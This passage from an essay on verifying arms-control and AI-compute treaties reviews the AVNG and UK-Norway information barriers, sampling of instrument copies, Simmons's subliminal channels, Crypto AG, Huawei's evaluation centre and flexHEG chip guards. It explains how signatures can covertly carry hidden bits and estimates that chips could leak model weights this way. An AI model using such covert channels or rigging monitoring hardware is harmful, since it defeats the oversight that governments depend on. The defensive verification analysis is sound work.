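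The AVNG kept its measurements only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. If somebody opened a door during a secret measurement, the system shut down and the data disappeared. The host could therefore be reasonably confident that an inspector who later got hold of the machine would find no measurements in it.

To give the monitor some confidence, the designers built the system with two modes. In secure mode, only the red and green lamps worked. In open mode, used for samples with no secrets, an external screen and printer also showed the full measurements, so that an inspector could compare them with the sample's known properties. The system entered open mode only when its sensors found a container with ring-shaped grooves cut into its sides, which ordinary wear could not produce.

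Correct results in open mode would be weak evidence about secure mode if the machine could work differently in the two modes, so the designers divided the work between two computers. A control computer received signals from the doors and from the sensors that recognised the grooves, while a measurement computer analysed the radiation. Data could pass only from the measurement computer to the control computer (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010, *AVNG Authentication Features*). The measurement computer therefore could not receive information about the mode from the control computer, and it ran the same calculation on every container.

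This is a good defence against a program that gives correct answers only when an inspector can see the details, but it has two gaps. First, the inspector has to be sure that the link is one-way in the actual machine as well as in the drawings. Second, if test samples give different readings from the material that inspectors would have to check, such a program could recognise the samples without any signal from the control computer. The test samples were plutonium dioxide, a compound of plutonium and oxygen, and Langner and colleagues had warned that unclassified samples could not truly represent that material.

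### The demonstration at Sarov

In June 2009 an American delegation visited Sarov for three days to see the AVNG in use. The instrument and the plutonium were in a secure area that the Americans could not enter, so they sat in a conference room elsewhere on the site with a telephone. Russian operators took the measurements in the mornings and filmed everything continuously. In the afternoons the Americans watched the film and questioned the Russian experts about it.

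The Americans needed to know that the film showed that morning's work, not an old recording. Each day they gave the Russians an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in the film. They also telephoned at times they chose and asked the operators to "smile and wave at the camera". They checked the times of the calls against the film and compared printouts from the open mode with what the film showed.

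*AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) reports that the operators tested three plutonium samples in open mode on the first two days. The 3.5-kilogram sample met all three conditions and produced three green lights. The two 1-kilogram samples were too light, and one also had too much plutonium-240. The operators also tested an imitation that emitted neutrons from californium and gamma rays from europium but contained no plutonium. The lights were correct every time.

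On the third day the operators used open mode to measure the 1-kilogram sample that had too much plutonium-240. They then filled in the grooves on its container, removed the external screen, switched on the alarms and measured it again as if it were secret. The lights were correct again. Finally, they deliberately created faults by opening doors during measurements, pressing the emergency stop and cutting the power, and the system shut down as designed. At the Americans' request, they also tried to calibrate the instrument with an empty container, and the calibration failed, as it should have.

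The observers could choose one of the samples, but they had few to choose from. The set included a 2-kilogram sample with an isotope ratio of 0.10, exactly on both thresholds, but Kondratov and colleagues list no measurement of it during the demonstration. The only plutonium sample they list for the secure mode should fail on both ratio and mass, and the operators knew which sample it was.

The demonstration was strong evidence that the instrument could measure plutonium correctly and protect the readings. Mayhew reports in *Verification Is Possible* that it satisfied Russian security officials. The demonstration was much weaker evidence that a green light in a real inspection could be trusted. A baggage tag proves that the film is recent, but it doesn't show what is inside the electronics, so a film of a rigged machine would have passed the same test. A hidden switch that the operator had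 to trigger could have stayed off for all three days.

The Americans had to take even the samples partly on trust. A Russian plant made them, and a Russian institute measured them and then sealed them in their containers. American scientists received the measurement data and confirmed that it matched the certificates. During the demonstration, the Russians checked the seals on camera. This was better evidence than a certificate alone, but the Americans still had to trust that the data came from those samples.

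Thron and colleagues concluded that authentication generally gives no absolute confidence and depends on building up many layers. Their list of what supported American confidence at Sarov includes the joint design, the documentation, the two modes and the seals. It does not include an American laboratory taking apart a second copy of the instrument.

The project also tested whether two wary governments could design an instrument together. Luke concluded in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* (2010) that they can, "though it requires a great deal of work". The technical experts met twice a year in the early stages and spoke by telephone every month, but Luke thought they should have communicated more. The work took so long that many of the people involved were replaced, which delayed it further. Budgets and policy decisions also contributed to the delays. It helped that the three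 questions the instrument had to answer were narrow, and that everyone had agreed in advance that it needed an information barrier. An AI enforcer would have a much broader specification. The AVNG also took eight years to go from contract to demonstration, and AI chips go through several generations in that time.

### Why the Initiative ended

The American and Russian governments closed the Trilateral Initiative in September 2002, almost seven years before the demonstration, but their laboratories kept working on the AVNG.

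The experts had reported no technical obstacle that would prevent IAEA verification, and the effort failed mostly for political reasons. The United States wanted both countries to submit similar amounts of plutonium in similar forms. It intended to submit whole pits, the plutonium cores of warheads, but the Russians wanted to melt theirs into 2-kilogram balls first. Russia's representative at the IAEA tried to get Moscow's permission to negotiate an agreement and failed. New administrations in both countries had other priorities, and a separate US-Russian agreement on plutonium in 2000 drew attention away. Mayhew adds that the parties had not settled the cost, unofficially estimated in one case at $10 million a year, or how to guarantee that the plutonium could never return to weapons.

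They had also not finished deciding how the IAEA would authenticate its equipment. If the IAEA supplied the equipment, each state would inspect it using secret methods, which could take 18 months. According to Mayhew, a state that rejected the equipment might not say why and might not give it back. The working group preferred that the states produce several copies, so that the IAEA could take one away for study and put the others under seal. The IAEA would have to authenticate the AVNG for itself before anyone could use it in an actual agreement.

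The group had also not decided how the parties would resolve an anomaly if the instrument showed a red light, or what it would mean for the rest of the plutonium. Diplomats can work this out afterwards if an instrument only reports, but the designers of an enforcer would have to settle it before they switched the system on.

The Initiative did leave behind a model legal agreement. Rockwood and Shea thought, in *Nuclear Disarmament*, that it could still be the basis for a new agreement.

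### The British and Norwegian information barrier

The United Kingdom and Norway began jointly designing an information barrier in 2007. They are allies, but Norway has no nuclear weapons and must not learn how to make them, so the British could not share secrets to help Norway check the design. The project was meant to find out how two parties can come to trust the same device, more than to produce a finished one.

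The partners kept the instrument simple, light, cheap and battery-powered, with electronic parts that anyone can buy. It checks whether the plutonium is weapons-grade but does not measure its mass. Hoibraten (2011) reports that the partners built two prototypes to one agreed design, one in each country. They also wrote the software in both Ada and assembly code to learn which version would be easier to authenticate. Ada is a programming language that people can read fairly easily, but an inspector also has to trust the compiler, the program that translates it for the machine. Assembly code is harder to write but much closer to the instructions that the processor carries out.

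Early tests used substitutes for plutonium. In autumn 2012 the partners took the instrument to Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, and measured real plutonium with inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear authority, present. The samples weighed hundreds of grams and varied in their isotope ratios. Afterwards the team changed the instrument to improve its accuracy, and in 2014 tested the new analysis on internationally recognised standards.

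In *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), Norway and the United Kingdom still called their measuring instrument a "research tool". It could confirm the presence of weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, where the team knew the right answer and could count the errors. The partners had not worked out how to interpret a pass or fail result for an unknown object in a working weapons facility. They also said that authenticating equipment to both sides' satisfaction, and then keeping it under a reliable chain of custody, was elaborate and slow.

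An exercise in December 2010 had shown how much a detector's surroundings matter. British staff played the hosts and Norwegians the inspectors at a site of the UK's Atomic Weapons Establishment. For security reasons, the hosts did not explain how the storage container was made, so the inspectors could not judge whether their seals or the radiation detector would work on it. The inspectors also learned too little about the building to be sure that the hosts could not fool the detector from outside. They left without a suitable plan for inspecting the site, even though both sides were friendly and wanted the exercise to succeed.

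The project's partners distinguished confidence, which rests on evidence, from trust, which is a belief about the other side's intentions. They warned that people who work together for a long time may mistake one for the other. The warning also applies to the AVNG, because the Americans who watched the demonstration had known the project and the people for years. A government that relies on such experts has to ask which part of their assurance would remain if strangers replaced the Russian team.

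Progress after that was modest. In the presentation *Disarmament Verification*, Norwegian participant Reistad (2016) described the field as "scientifically unexplored", with few laboratories and few approaches tried. Syed, Hustveit and colleagues (2021) applied the method to spent reactor fuel in *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*.

The United States and the United Kingdom could go further because a 1958 agreement lets them exchange nuclear secrets. According to the US nuclear weapons agency, NNSA, they tested measuring methods on real warheads between 2000 and 2015 and concluded that monitoring warheads is technically feasible. Any secrets a method leaked would have stayed between two governments that were allowed to share them. Rivals would have to rely on such a method without being able to test it on each other's weapons first.

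### A procedure for the last private inspection

Neither side will let the other be the last to examine the instrument in private before a real measurement. Once the instrument has measured a secret object, the host will not let the monitor take the instrument away, in case it still contains data.

MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, proposed a procedure in six steps at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory:

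1. The two sides design the instrument together and cooperate as far as possible in building it.
2. The host examines several identical copies and certifies them.
3. The monitor picks one copy at random for the measurement and one or more to take home. The others become spares, under seals from both sides.
4. The monitor takes its copies apart at home and runs any tests it likes.
5. Both sides together test the copy that they will use.
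6. They carry out the measurement.

The host makes the last private inspection of the copy of the instrument that goes into use. The monitor never examines that copy alone, but it can examine other copies for as long as it wants. Since the host doesn't know which copies the monitor will pick, it can't prepare a sound one for the laboratory and a rigged one for the measurement.

The two sides need to design an instrument together from the start because neither can easily add what it needs later. Karpius and Williams (1999), in *Designing minimum functionality AMS hardware*, found that authentication had been an afterthought in most systems and that these systems had run into serious practical problems. Under the Los Alamos proposal, neither side may include a "black box", meaning any part or procedure that the other does not fully understand, and either side can veto the design. The two sides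 want similar things, since simple circuits, separate modules and full documentation help both.

The joint tests in step five are a weak point. Testing an instrument for weapons plutonium takes kilograms of plutonium, and the host would own the material and know which sample was inside. An electronic device that imitates the detectors' signals could replace the plutonium, but it would leave the detectors untested. In 2012 MacArthur and colleagues knew of no thorough study of what tests a host could allow. They also did not consider what would happen if one government didn't want the agreement to succeed. They assumed that both did, which rivals setting up an AI enforcer could not assume.

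### What random selection can and cannot catch

Suppose the two sides make ten copies, and the host secretly rigs one. The monitor picks one copy to use and five to take apart, and keeps the other four as spares. The inspectors will recognise the change if they open the rigged copy.

The rigged copy has a 10 per cent chance of going into use, in which case the host succeeds, and a 50 per cent chance of going to the monitor's laboratory, in which case the monitor catches the host. In the other 40 per cent of cases it stays among the spares, where it does not help the host for now.

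Rigging more copies lowers the host's chance of cheating undetected, which requires the copy in use to be rigged and all five copies in the laboratory to be clean. If the host rigs *r* copies, that chance is *r*/10 multiplied by the chance that the five laboratory copies, drawn from the other nine, are all clean.

| Copies rigged | Rigged copy in use and none found | Monitor finds a rigged copy |
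|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 8.9% | 78% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 92% |
| 4 | 1.9% | 98% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| 6 or more | 0% | 100% |

The host's best chance is therefore 10 per cent. Taking more copies apart would not reduce it, because the monitor cannot take apart the copy that goes into use. Even if the monitor took apart the other nine, it would catch a host that rigged one copy only 90 per cent of the time. To reduce the host's chance, the two sides have to make more copies, which is expensive. MacArthur and colleagues recommended building instruments from small modules, so that the sides could make and exchange many copies of a module without paying for whole machines.

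Whether a 10 per cent chance of successful cheating is low enough depends on the stakes. With one rigged copy, the host is five times as likely to be caught as to succeed, so cheating is worthwhile only if it would gain more than five times as much from success as it would lose from being caught. Those odds would probably deter a country from hiding a few kilograms of plutonium, but they might not deter one that expected to gain a decisive lead in AI. If the sides made ten new copies for every inspection, and the host rigged one each time until it either succeeded or was caught, it would have a one in six chance of succeeding before it was caught.

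The monitor could take its copies home and open them after the measurement, but it might then discover cheating only after a fake had passed. Late discovery may be good enough for an instrument that counts warheads, but the parties would want the results before they switched on an enforcer with power over a country's data centres.

All these figures hold only if nobody changes the copies after the monitor has chosen them. MacArthur and colleagues stress that random selection still requires authentication. The monitor can do this in its own laboratory, where there is plenty of time, but it then has to keep track of a machine inside the host's facility. If the host had a 20 per cent chance of opening the seals and swapping the chosen copy unnoticed, it would do better to wait and swap than to rig a copy beforehand.

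Random selection does not protect against a shared flaw, which is a defect in the common design. Suppose the agreed program has an error that makes it accept a particular mixture of other radioactive materials as plutonium. Whichever of the ten copies the monitor picks for use will have the error, and the five in the laboratory will match the drawings and each other perfectly. Inspectors can catch the flaw only by recognising it in the design itself, and making a hundred copies would not improve their chances. It may be an honest mistake that one side finds first, or something that one side's engineers put there on purpose and their partners approved without understanding it.

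The same applies to software and trained AI models, which are easy to copy exactly. Two governments could make a million copies of an enforcer's weights and confirm that they all match. They would then know that nobody had altered any of the copies, but not whether the original model was fair. Chips are different because each one is a separate physical object, so inspectors can sample them at random, much as they would instruments.

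### Sharing instruments with the party under inspection

The AVNG and the British-Norwegian barrier never went into regular service, but the IAEA has rules for sharing working instruments with the states and companies it inspects. Modern nuclear plants are large and highly automated, and the operator often needs the same measurements as the inspectors. Inspection agreements also commit the IAEA to using a state's own accounting system and avoiding unnecessary duplication.

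*Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) gives reasons for and against the IAEA sharing equipment. Sharing lets the IAEA collect data that it could not easily get with its own equipment. It also divides the cost, disturbs the plant less, and exposes inspectors and technicians to less radiation. But it may cast doubt on the IAEA's independence, and authentication may cost so much that sharing no longer saves money. A state that knows exactly how an instrument performs can also find it easier to deceive the IAEA, especially if it sees the data too.

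An IAEA deputy director general must approve each arrangement, and specialists must analyse how someone could defeat the equipment in that use. The IAEA should take part in the design from an early stage. The equipment stays under seal, and the partner may not open it unless the IAEA is present, even if it breaks down. Only the IAEA may approve and install software updates.

The IAEA also controls when its partner sees the data. Every measurement has error, and an operator who knew the inspectors' result could adjust its own declaration to exploit that error. If the instrument read slightly high, the operator could remove a little material and declare an amount that still seemed to match the reading. The operator therefore has to declare its amount before the IAEA shares any results. When a motion sensor triggers a camera, the IAEA also hides the trigger signal, so that nobody can learn how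 much movement the sensor will miss.

Tolk and Zendel assume an opponent with the resources of a state. The opponent knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys, can get a copy to practise on, and can manufacture an exact replacement for any enclosure it damages. They write that, without adequate protection, "I don't know" is the only valid answer to the question of whether anyone has ever tampered with IAEA equipment.

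*An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) suggests starting where the operator's data is least sensitive. Its example is a plant that packs spent reactor fuel into canisters for burial. The plant's cranes already record each load's weight and destination, and inspectors could use those records to follow the fuel. A device that copies the signal close to the sensor would give inspectors their own authenticated version, and engineers have tried one at Springfields, a British nuclear site. Data centres have similar records, such as power use and chip operating logs, but laboratories would probably regard some of them as much more sensitive than the weight of a canister.

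Partners in these arrangements often ask the IAEA why it doesn't trust them. Tolk and Zendel reply that the trust these partners want would let them alter the equipment or the data, and that the IAEA must treat them as potential adversaries unless its director general orders otherwise. States accept this treatment from an international agency with no weapons programme of its own. The United States and China could apply most of the IAEA's conditions to a shared enforcer, but neither would let the other be the only party that can open it or install its updates.

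## How an agreed design can secretly serve one side

In 1978 the United States considered a system that would let the Soviet Union count American nuclear missiles without learning where they were. Experts had already approved the design when Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, realised that the agreed messages could secretly carry the locations to Moscow. Each message would still have passed the checks the Americans planned.

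### Counting missiles without locating them

*Nuclear Command and Control*, a textbook chapter on the security of nuclear weapons, describes a plan to hide 100 missiles among 1,000 silos. Giant trucks would move the missiles between silos at random, and observers would be unable to tell whether a truck was carrying one. To be sure of destroying the missiles, the Soviets would have had to hit all 1,000 silos, which seemed impractical.

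The Soviets needed evidence that the field did not hold 300 missiles. Each silo would therefore contain a sealed Soviet sensor package that reported one bit, indicating whether the silo held a missile. The reports would reach Moscow through an American monitoring station. More than 100 positive reports would mean the United States had broken the agreement.

Because the reports passed through American hands, the Americans could have changed "missile" to "no missile". *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts that the Soviets would have needed the packages to sign their reports with digital signatures that the Soviets could verify and the Americans could not forge. A digital signature is a number that a device calculates from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the number, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it.

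As hosts, the Americans wanted to be sure that the packages sent nothing except the agreed bit, so they had to be able to read every message before passing it on. In older codes, the same key reads and writes messages, so a host who had the key could also forge them. The Soviets could have handed over such a key only after each message had gone, and the Americans would have had to trust them until then. Public-key cryptography, new in the 1970s, uses separate keys. With the public key, the Americans could read each message in advance without being able to write one.

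Sandia had faced the same problem with sensors for monitoring a ban on nuclear tests. Its designers also worried that a government might disown an embarrassing report by claiming that the official who held the key had defected and forged the report. They therefore designed each sensor package to generate its own key after both sides had sealed it, so that no official ever held one.

This scheme would fail if a package could send even a few bits more than it should. Ten bits are enough to identify one of the 1,000 silos, since they can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. If every package that detected a missile added ten hidden bits to its report, the Soviets would know which 100 silos to attack, and the 900 empty ones would no longer hide the missiles. One hidden bit per report could also be enough if the Soviets could tell which reports came from the same package. Ten reports would then identify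 the silo, unless the trucks had moved the missile in the meantime.

### Two valid signatures for one message

The trick works when a message has more than one valid signature. Suppose the number 15 stands for "missile", and a signature is valid if its square leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 77. Both 13 and 20 are valid signatures, because 13² = 169 = 2 × 77 + 15 and 20² = 400 = 5 × 77 + 15.

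The Soviets secretly decide that their package will sign with 13 to send a hidden 0 and with 20 to send a hidden 1. The Americans square whichever number arrives, divide by 77, get a remainder of 15, and conclude that the package has reported a missile and nothing else. They have read the message correctly, but the choice of signature also carries a second bit that they don't notice. The numbers 57 and 64 are valid signatures too, and a choice among four signatures can carry two hidden bits. A real system would use numbers hundreds of digits long, so that nobody could find a valid signature without knowing the secret factors, which here are 7 and 11.

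Simmons (1985) called this a subliminal channel in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*. In his simplest version, hiding bits makes messages easier to forge. His example is a 48-bit message followed by 16 zeros, which show the receiver that it is genuine. A forger who sends a random number has 1 chance in 65,536 of producing an acceptable message. Giving every message two valid forms hides one bit and doubles that chance to 1 in 32,768. Hiding ten bits would raise it to 1 in 64.

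Newer signature schemes removed that cost, because they already allowed a huge number of valid signatures for each message. In one of them, by Taher ElGamal, the signer has a secret number *u* and picks a fresh random number *r* for each message *m*. The signer calculates *x* from *r* with a formula that nobody knows how to reverse in practice, and then finds the *y* that satisfies

*m = ux + ry*

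in a form of arithmetic where numbers wrap round after a fixed limit, like hours on a clock. The signature consists of *x* and *y*. A partner who knows *u* can rearrange the equation to *r = (m − ux) ÷ y*. The signer can therefore put a secret message in place of *r*, and everyone else will see the random-looking signature that they expect.

To use this method, the partner must know the signing key, which would also let it forge reports. In *Subliminal Communication is Easy Using the DSA* (1994), a later paper on a signature scheme that became an American standard, Simmons acknowledged that the method had several shortcomings. If each package generated its own key after sealing, with no hidden way for Moscow to learn it, Moscow could not use the method.

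But another method does not need the key. The package tries random numbers until ten agreed bits of the signature, say bits 72 to 81, match the silo's address. This takes about 1,000 attempts on average, which is little work for a computer, and Moscow only has to read those ten bits.

As a remedy, *Nuclear Command and Control* proposes a scheme such as RSA, in a form that allows exactly one valid signature for each message, so the package can't hide information in its choice of signature. The package could still send information in other ways, such as by slightly delaying a report, so the hosts would also need to control the timing.

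An AI enforcer could leak far more than ten bits. Simmons wrote in 1998 that the most popular signature schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits in each signature. Suppose each of the 10,000 chips in a Texas data centre signed a report every minute stating that it was below the training cap. At 200 hidden bits per report, the chips could send out about 130 gigabytes a year, enough for all the weights of a model with 65 billion parameters. An information barrier could prevent a leak this large by showing only a red or green lamp instead of releasing signed digital reports.

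### How reliable the missile story is

The mathematics is sound, but parts of the historical background are doubtful. According to an account on ScienceBlogs, the company TRW developed the system with the NSA, the American code-breaking agency, to verify the SALT II arms treaty of 1979. In this account, the treaty limited the United States to 100 Minuteman missiles. One reader objected that SALT II required no reduction in Minuteman missiles, and suggested that Simmons had confused them with the MX, a newer missile.

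The reader was probably right about the treaty. The United States had about 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and kept them there after 1979. Gizmodo's *How to Hide a Nuclear Missile* and Science for the People's *Launch On Warning* both describe the plan to shuffle missiles among many shelters, which the press called a shell game, as a plan for the MX. The version President Carter approved in 1979 had 200 missiles and 4,600 shelters, so the numbers do not match either. Simmons wrote his history about 20 years after the events, and it includes illustrations based on old notes that he no longer understood.

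His 1985 paper, written closer to the events, partly supports him. In it he says he first thought of the subliminal channel as a way to cheat in systems for verifying treaties, though the treaty he names is the nuclear test ban. He may therefore have misremembered which missiles the plan concerned without being wrong about the flaw.

The NSA accepted that the flaw existed in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice. That is plausible if the hosts choose the signature scheme, but in the American plan the Soviets were to build the cryptographic part of each package. Another reader of the blog suggested that the Americans left the choice of method to the Soviets in the hope of learning about Soviet cryptography. If so, they also gave the Soviets the freedom they needed to cheat.

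The United States never used the system, which Simmons attributes to its cost. *Nuclear Command and Control* reports that a later missile treaty relied on samples instead. The Soviets could name 20 silos, and the Americans would open them for Soviet satellites to photograph. This method has no electronics to rig, but its count is much rougher. With 100 missiles in 1,000 silos, the photographs would show two missiles on average. If the Americans had secretly doubled the number to 200, the photographs would still show two or fewer about a fifth of the time.

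### Buying from a neutral supplier

If neither rival trusts the other to build a device, they might buy it from a company in a neutral country. Many governments did this with cipher machines during the Cold War, and Crypto AG, in Switzerland, was one of the most successful suppliers. From 1970, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned the company.

The founder, Boris Hagelin, had been helping the Americans since the 1950s. Under an informal understanding with the American codebreaker William Friedman, he limited which countries could buy his best machines. In 1970 the two agencies bought the company for about $5.75 million, through a foundation in Liechtenstein that hid their ownership. More than 120 countries used its products, including Iran, India, Pakistan, Argentina and the Vatican. The Soviet Union and China never did, because they suspected the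 company's links to the West.

A message that an embassy encrypted on one machine could be decrypted correctly on another, and it looked like random letters to anyone without the key. But the agencies had altered the scrambling method. NSA specialists designed versions with hidden regularities that reduced the work of breaking a message, in some cases from months to seconds, while friendly governments received secure versions. The designers wanted weaknesses that the usual statistical tests would not detect and that would look like ordinary mistakes if found.

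Some employees and customers became suspicious. Mengia Caflisch, an engineer who joined the company in 1978, noticed weaknesses and designed a stronger method. About 50 machines using it left the factory before management stopped production. After the Falklands War of 1982, the Argentine government suspected that its machines had exposed its messages. The company sent an expert who said the Americans had probably broken an older speech scrambler, and the Argentines kept buying. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 and held him for nine months, although he knew nothing about the ownership.

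The BND sold its share in 1993, but the CIA remained an owner until the company broke up in 2018, after nearly half a century. Some reporters published parts of the story as early as the 1990s. The *Washington Post*, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF revealed the whole arrangement in February 2020, using a CIA history of the operation.

Swiss neutrality did not protect the customers, and it may have harmed them by making them less careful. A neutral government can also have its own interests. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that the country's intelligence service had known about the rigged machines since 1993 and later benefited from them. If the United States and China bought their enforcer from a company in a third country, each would have to investigate who owned the company, who employed its designers, and who might buy it later. Each would also need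 its own experts to examine the design, and a state that can do that well has less need for a neutral supplier.

### How the hotline avoided the problem

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Moscow-Washington hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It was a teleprinter link for urgent messages between the two governments, and it had to keep third parties from reading or faking them.

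The link used one-time tapes. Each tape carries a long series of random characters, and the machine combines each character of the message with the next one on the tape. The receiver reverses the process with an identical tape. Both sides use each tape only once. If the characters are truly random and the tapes stay secret, nobody can break the message, however much computing power they have.

The United States and the Soviet Union each made the tapes for the messages it sent and delivered matching copies through its embassy in the other capital, so neither had to trust the other's random numbers to protect its own messages. The cipher machine was a commercially available Norwegian model. Since it only combined the message with the tape, neither country had to reveal its secret methods, and both countries' engineers could easily check whether the machine worked correctly.

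Wherever part of an enforcer needs secret keys, each party could likewise supply the keys that protect its own interests. But the hotline was an easier case, because both governments were entitled to read every message on it and neither had to fear that the machine would reveal too much to the other. The packages in the silos had to hide information from the country that built them, and supplying separate keys does not achieve that.

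### Inspecting a rival's code

A state could also accept a device from a supplier it distrusts and inspect everything inside. Britain tried this with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Huawei had won a major contract with BT, the largest British telephone company, and its equipment later spread to most of the country's networks. In 2010 the government and Huawei agreed to set up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) to look for weaknesses in Huawei's products.

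Huawei owned the centre and paid for it, but the staff were British citizens with the security clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers. Its early managing director had spent 40 years at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. From 2014 a board supervised the work, with a GCHQ executive as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report* (2015), a government review had found that the centre was the best way to keep complete access to Huawei's products, code and engineers. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year and found no major concerns.

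The inspectors read source code, the text that programmers write, but telephone networks run binaries, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from that text. Reviewing the source is useful only if the binary in the network was compiled from it. The obvious test is for the inspectors to compile the source themselves and compare the result with the binary Huawei delivered.

Matching a binary to its source code is difficult because two honest attempts to compile the same code can give different results. Some compilers behave slightly differently each time, and others depend on the computer's settings. The centre therefore looked for equivalent binaries rather than identical ones. Even with a perfect match, the inspectors would have to trust the compiler, which can itself contain hidden tampering.

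### What the board concluded each year

In 2015 the board was satisfied that the arrangement sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. It reached the same conclusion in its *Annual Report 2016*, which described matching the source code to the binaries as "very challenging" but the early work as promising. The 2017 report, *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre*, repeated that conclusion about the risks.

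But by then the centre had run into two serious problems, which the board described again in its *Annual Report 2018*. Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the source code, and its engineers could not compile a product twice and get a consistent result. For years the inspectors had been examining incomplete code that they could not match to the equipment in use. Huawei sent all the code again, three months ahead of schedule, and the new packages were larger. After much work, the two teams reproduced one product out of four in a trial. The board reduced its verdict to "limited assurance".

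The *Annual Report 2019* described a worse situation. No British operator could use the one reproducible product, because it was not compatible with other equipment in their networks. The inspectors had found that Huawei compiled its software on computers that still contained old code and leftovers from earlier work. Components with the same version number sometimes differed significantly. The centre had reported many of these problems in 2016, and Huawei had rejected the findings. The board concluded that nobody could yet be confident that the source code the inspectors read was the code used to build the software in British networks.

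The inspectors also reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018, after evaluating 39 products. The National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that led this work, blamed poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused the defects. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its software.

The board's *Annual Report 2020* found limited progress and still gave only limited assurance. Silicon UK's *Oversight Board Again Flags Huawei Security Concerns* quotes the board's warning that one improvement might be a "point-fix" for particular products. The *Annual Report 2021* found that software quality had not improved overall during 2020. Capacity's *Try harder, disappointed UK cyber security report tells Huawei* says Huawei pointed to passages in the same report that praised its progress. The government then stopped publishing the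 reports, a decision City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* attributes to a minister.

In July 2020 the British government, without the board's involvement, ordered operators to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, mainly because American sanctions would force Huawei to redesign its products around different chips. Two rivals that relied on inspecting an enforcer would face the same difficulty whenever a supplier or an export rule changed, because much of what they had learned about the old version might not apply to the new one.

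British officials defended the centre with some reason, since it had found the problems and Huawei had continued to cooperate. But Huawei had a strong commercial reason to cooperate, and the centre had about 40 skilled people by the end of 2019. Even with these advantages, and after nearly a decade, its staff still could not show, for most products, that they had read the right code.

### Designs one can read and designs one can vouch for

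A government's engineers may understand what every part of a design is supposed to do and still be unwilling to stake their country's security on the claim that it does nothing else. For example, in Huawei's software for a mobile-phone base station, inspectors found functions whose names indicated that they copied data safely, checking that it would fit into the space available. A line elsewhere in the code redefined one of these functions as the ordinary, unsafe version, so an inspector who read only the part that used the function would have believed that the check was there.

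The inspectors could not have vouched for the software even if every binary had matched its source. As the board pointed out, a match shows neither that the code is well written nor that it is secure. The same base-station software included parts of OpenSSL, an encryption library whose source code anyone could read, and still contained ten OpenSSL flaws that other people had already published, some as early as 2006.

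Openness helps because more experts can look for mistakes, but they may not find them in time. Simmons demonstrated one of his subliminal channels in a signature scheme that three well-known cryptographers had published. The mathematician John Pollard broke the scheme in the week after Simmons presented his paper.

It is also hard to tell whether a flaw is deliberate. The people who weakened Crypto AG's machines wanted the flaws to look like human error, as many of the flaws in Huawei's code did. The British judgement that China had not planted the defects in Huawei's code may well be correct, but an inspector cannot establish it from the code alone. Two governments examining an enforcer would do better to treat every serious flaw as dangerous, whoever caused it. They would also avoid an argument about motives that neither could win.

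Rivals could make an enforcer easier to vouch for by keeping it small and requiring from the start that each side can compile the whole program with its own tools and get the same binary. The British asked for this when Huawei's products were already in use, and the centre eventually advised rebuilding the company's entire process from scratch. The two sides would also have to remove every choice the device does not need, because a freely chosen random number can carry a secret message. These rules would exclude many convenient features and would be very difficult to apply to a system that interprets a treaty or judges suspicious behaviour.

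Inspection also gives the inspectors knowledge they could misuse. Shape of Code's *The 2019 Huawei cyber security evaluation report* raised the possibility that the evaluation centre's real purpose was to find flaws that GCHQ could use for spying. The blog's only evidence was the staff's high security clearance, and the centre did report large numbers of flaws to Huawei and the operators. But nobody outside the centre could know whether it reported all of them. American and Chinese inspectors of a shared enforcer would have the same opportunity to keep flaws secret. An agreement could require them to disclose every flaw they found, but neither government could prove that the other's experts had withheld one.

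## Chips and circuits that neither side has to take on trust

An enforcer with flawless software can still give false results if its chip contains a hidden circuit. Inspectors can check a program by compiling it again and comparing the two versions, but they have no such test for a chip. To see a chip's smallest parts, they usually have to grind it open and put it under an electron microscope, which destroys it. Some researchers hope to make complicated chips trustworthy anyway, through joint design, supervised factories and sampling. Others want to build an enforcer's critical parts from devices so simple, or so easy to watch, that neither side has to trust a complicated chip.

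### A guard on every AI chip

Aarne and Petrie had the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, in mind when they compared agreements that only report breaches with agreements that enforce rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a small "guarantee processor" that sits between each AI chip and the rest of the data centre and can read all the data and instructions going in and out. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both chips. Together, the processor and the enclosure would take the place of a trusted third party.

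Under the training cap, the guarantee processor on each chip in Texas would count that chip's operations and sign the count with a secret key. The processors would exchange their counts in encrypted form and add them up. Beijing would receive only a signed statement that the training run had used fewer than 10^25 operations. If the treaty allowed enforcement, the processors would also stop the chips at the cap.

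If somebody tries to open the enclosure, its sensors trigger a circuit that wipes the secret keys. The circuit can also blow many microscopic fuses in the AI chip, permanently disabling it. The designers keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Otherwise, a host would have to fear that a rival could destroy its computers by sending a message.

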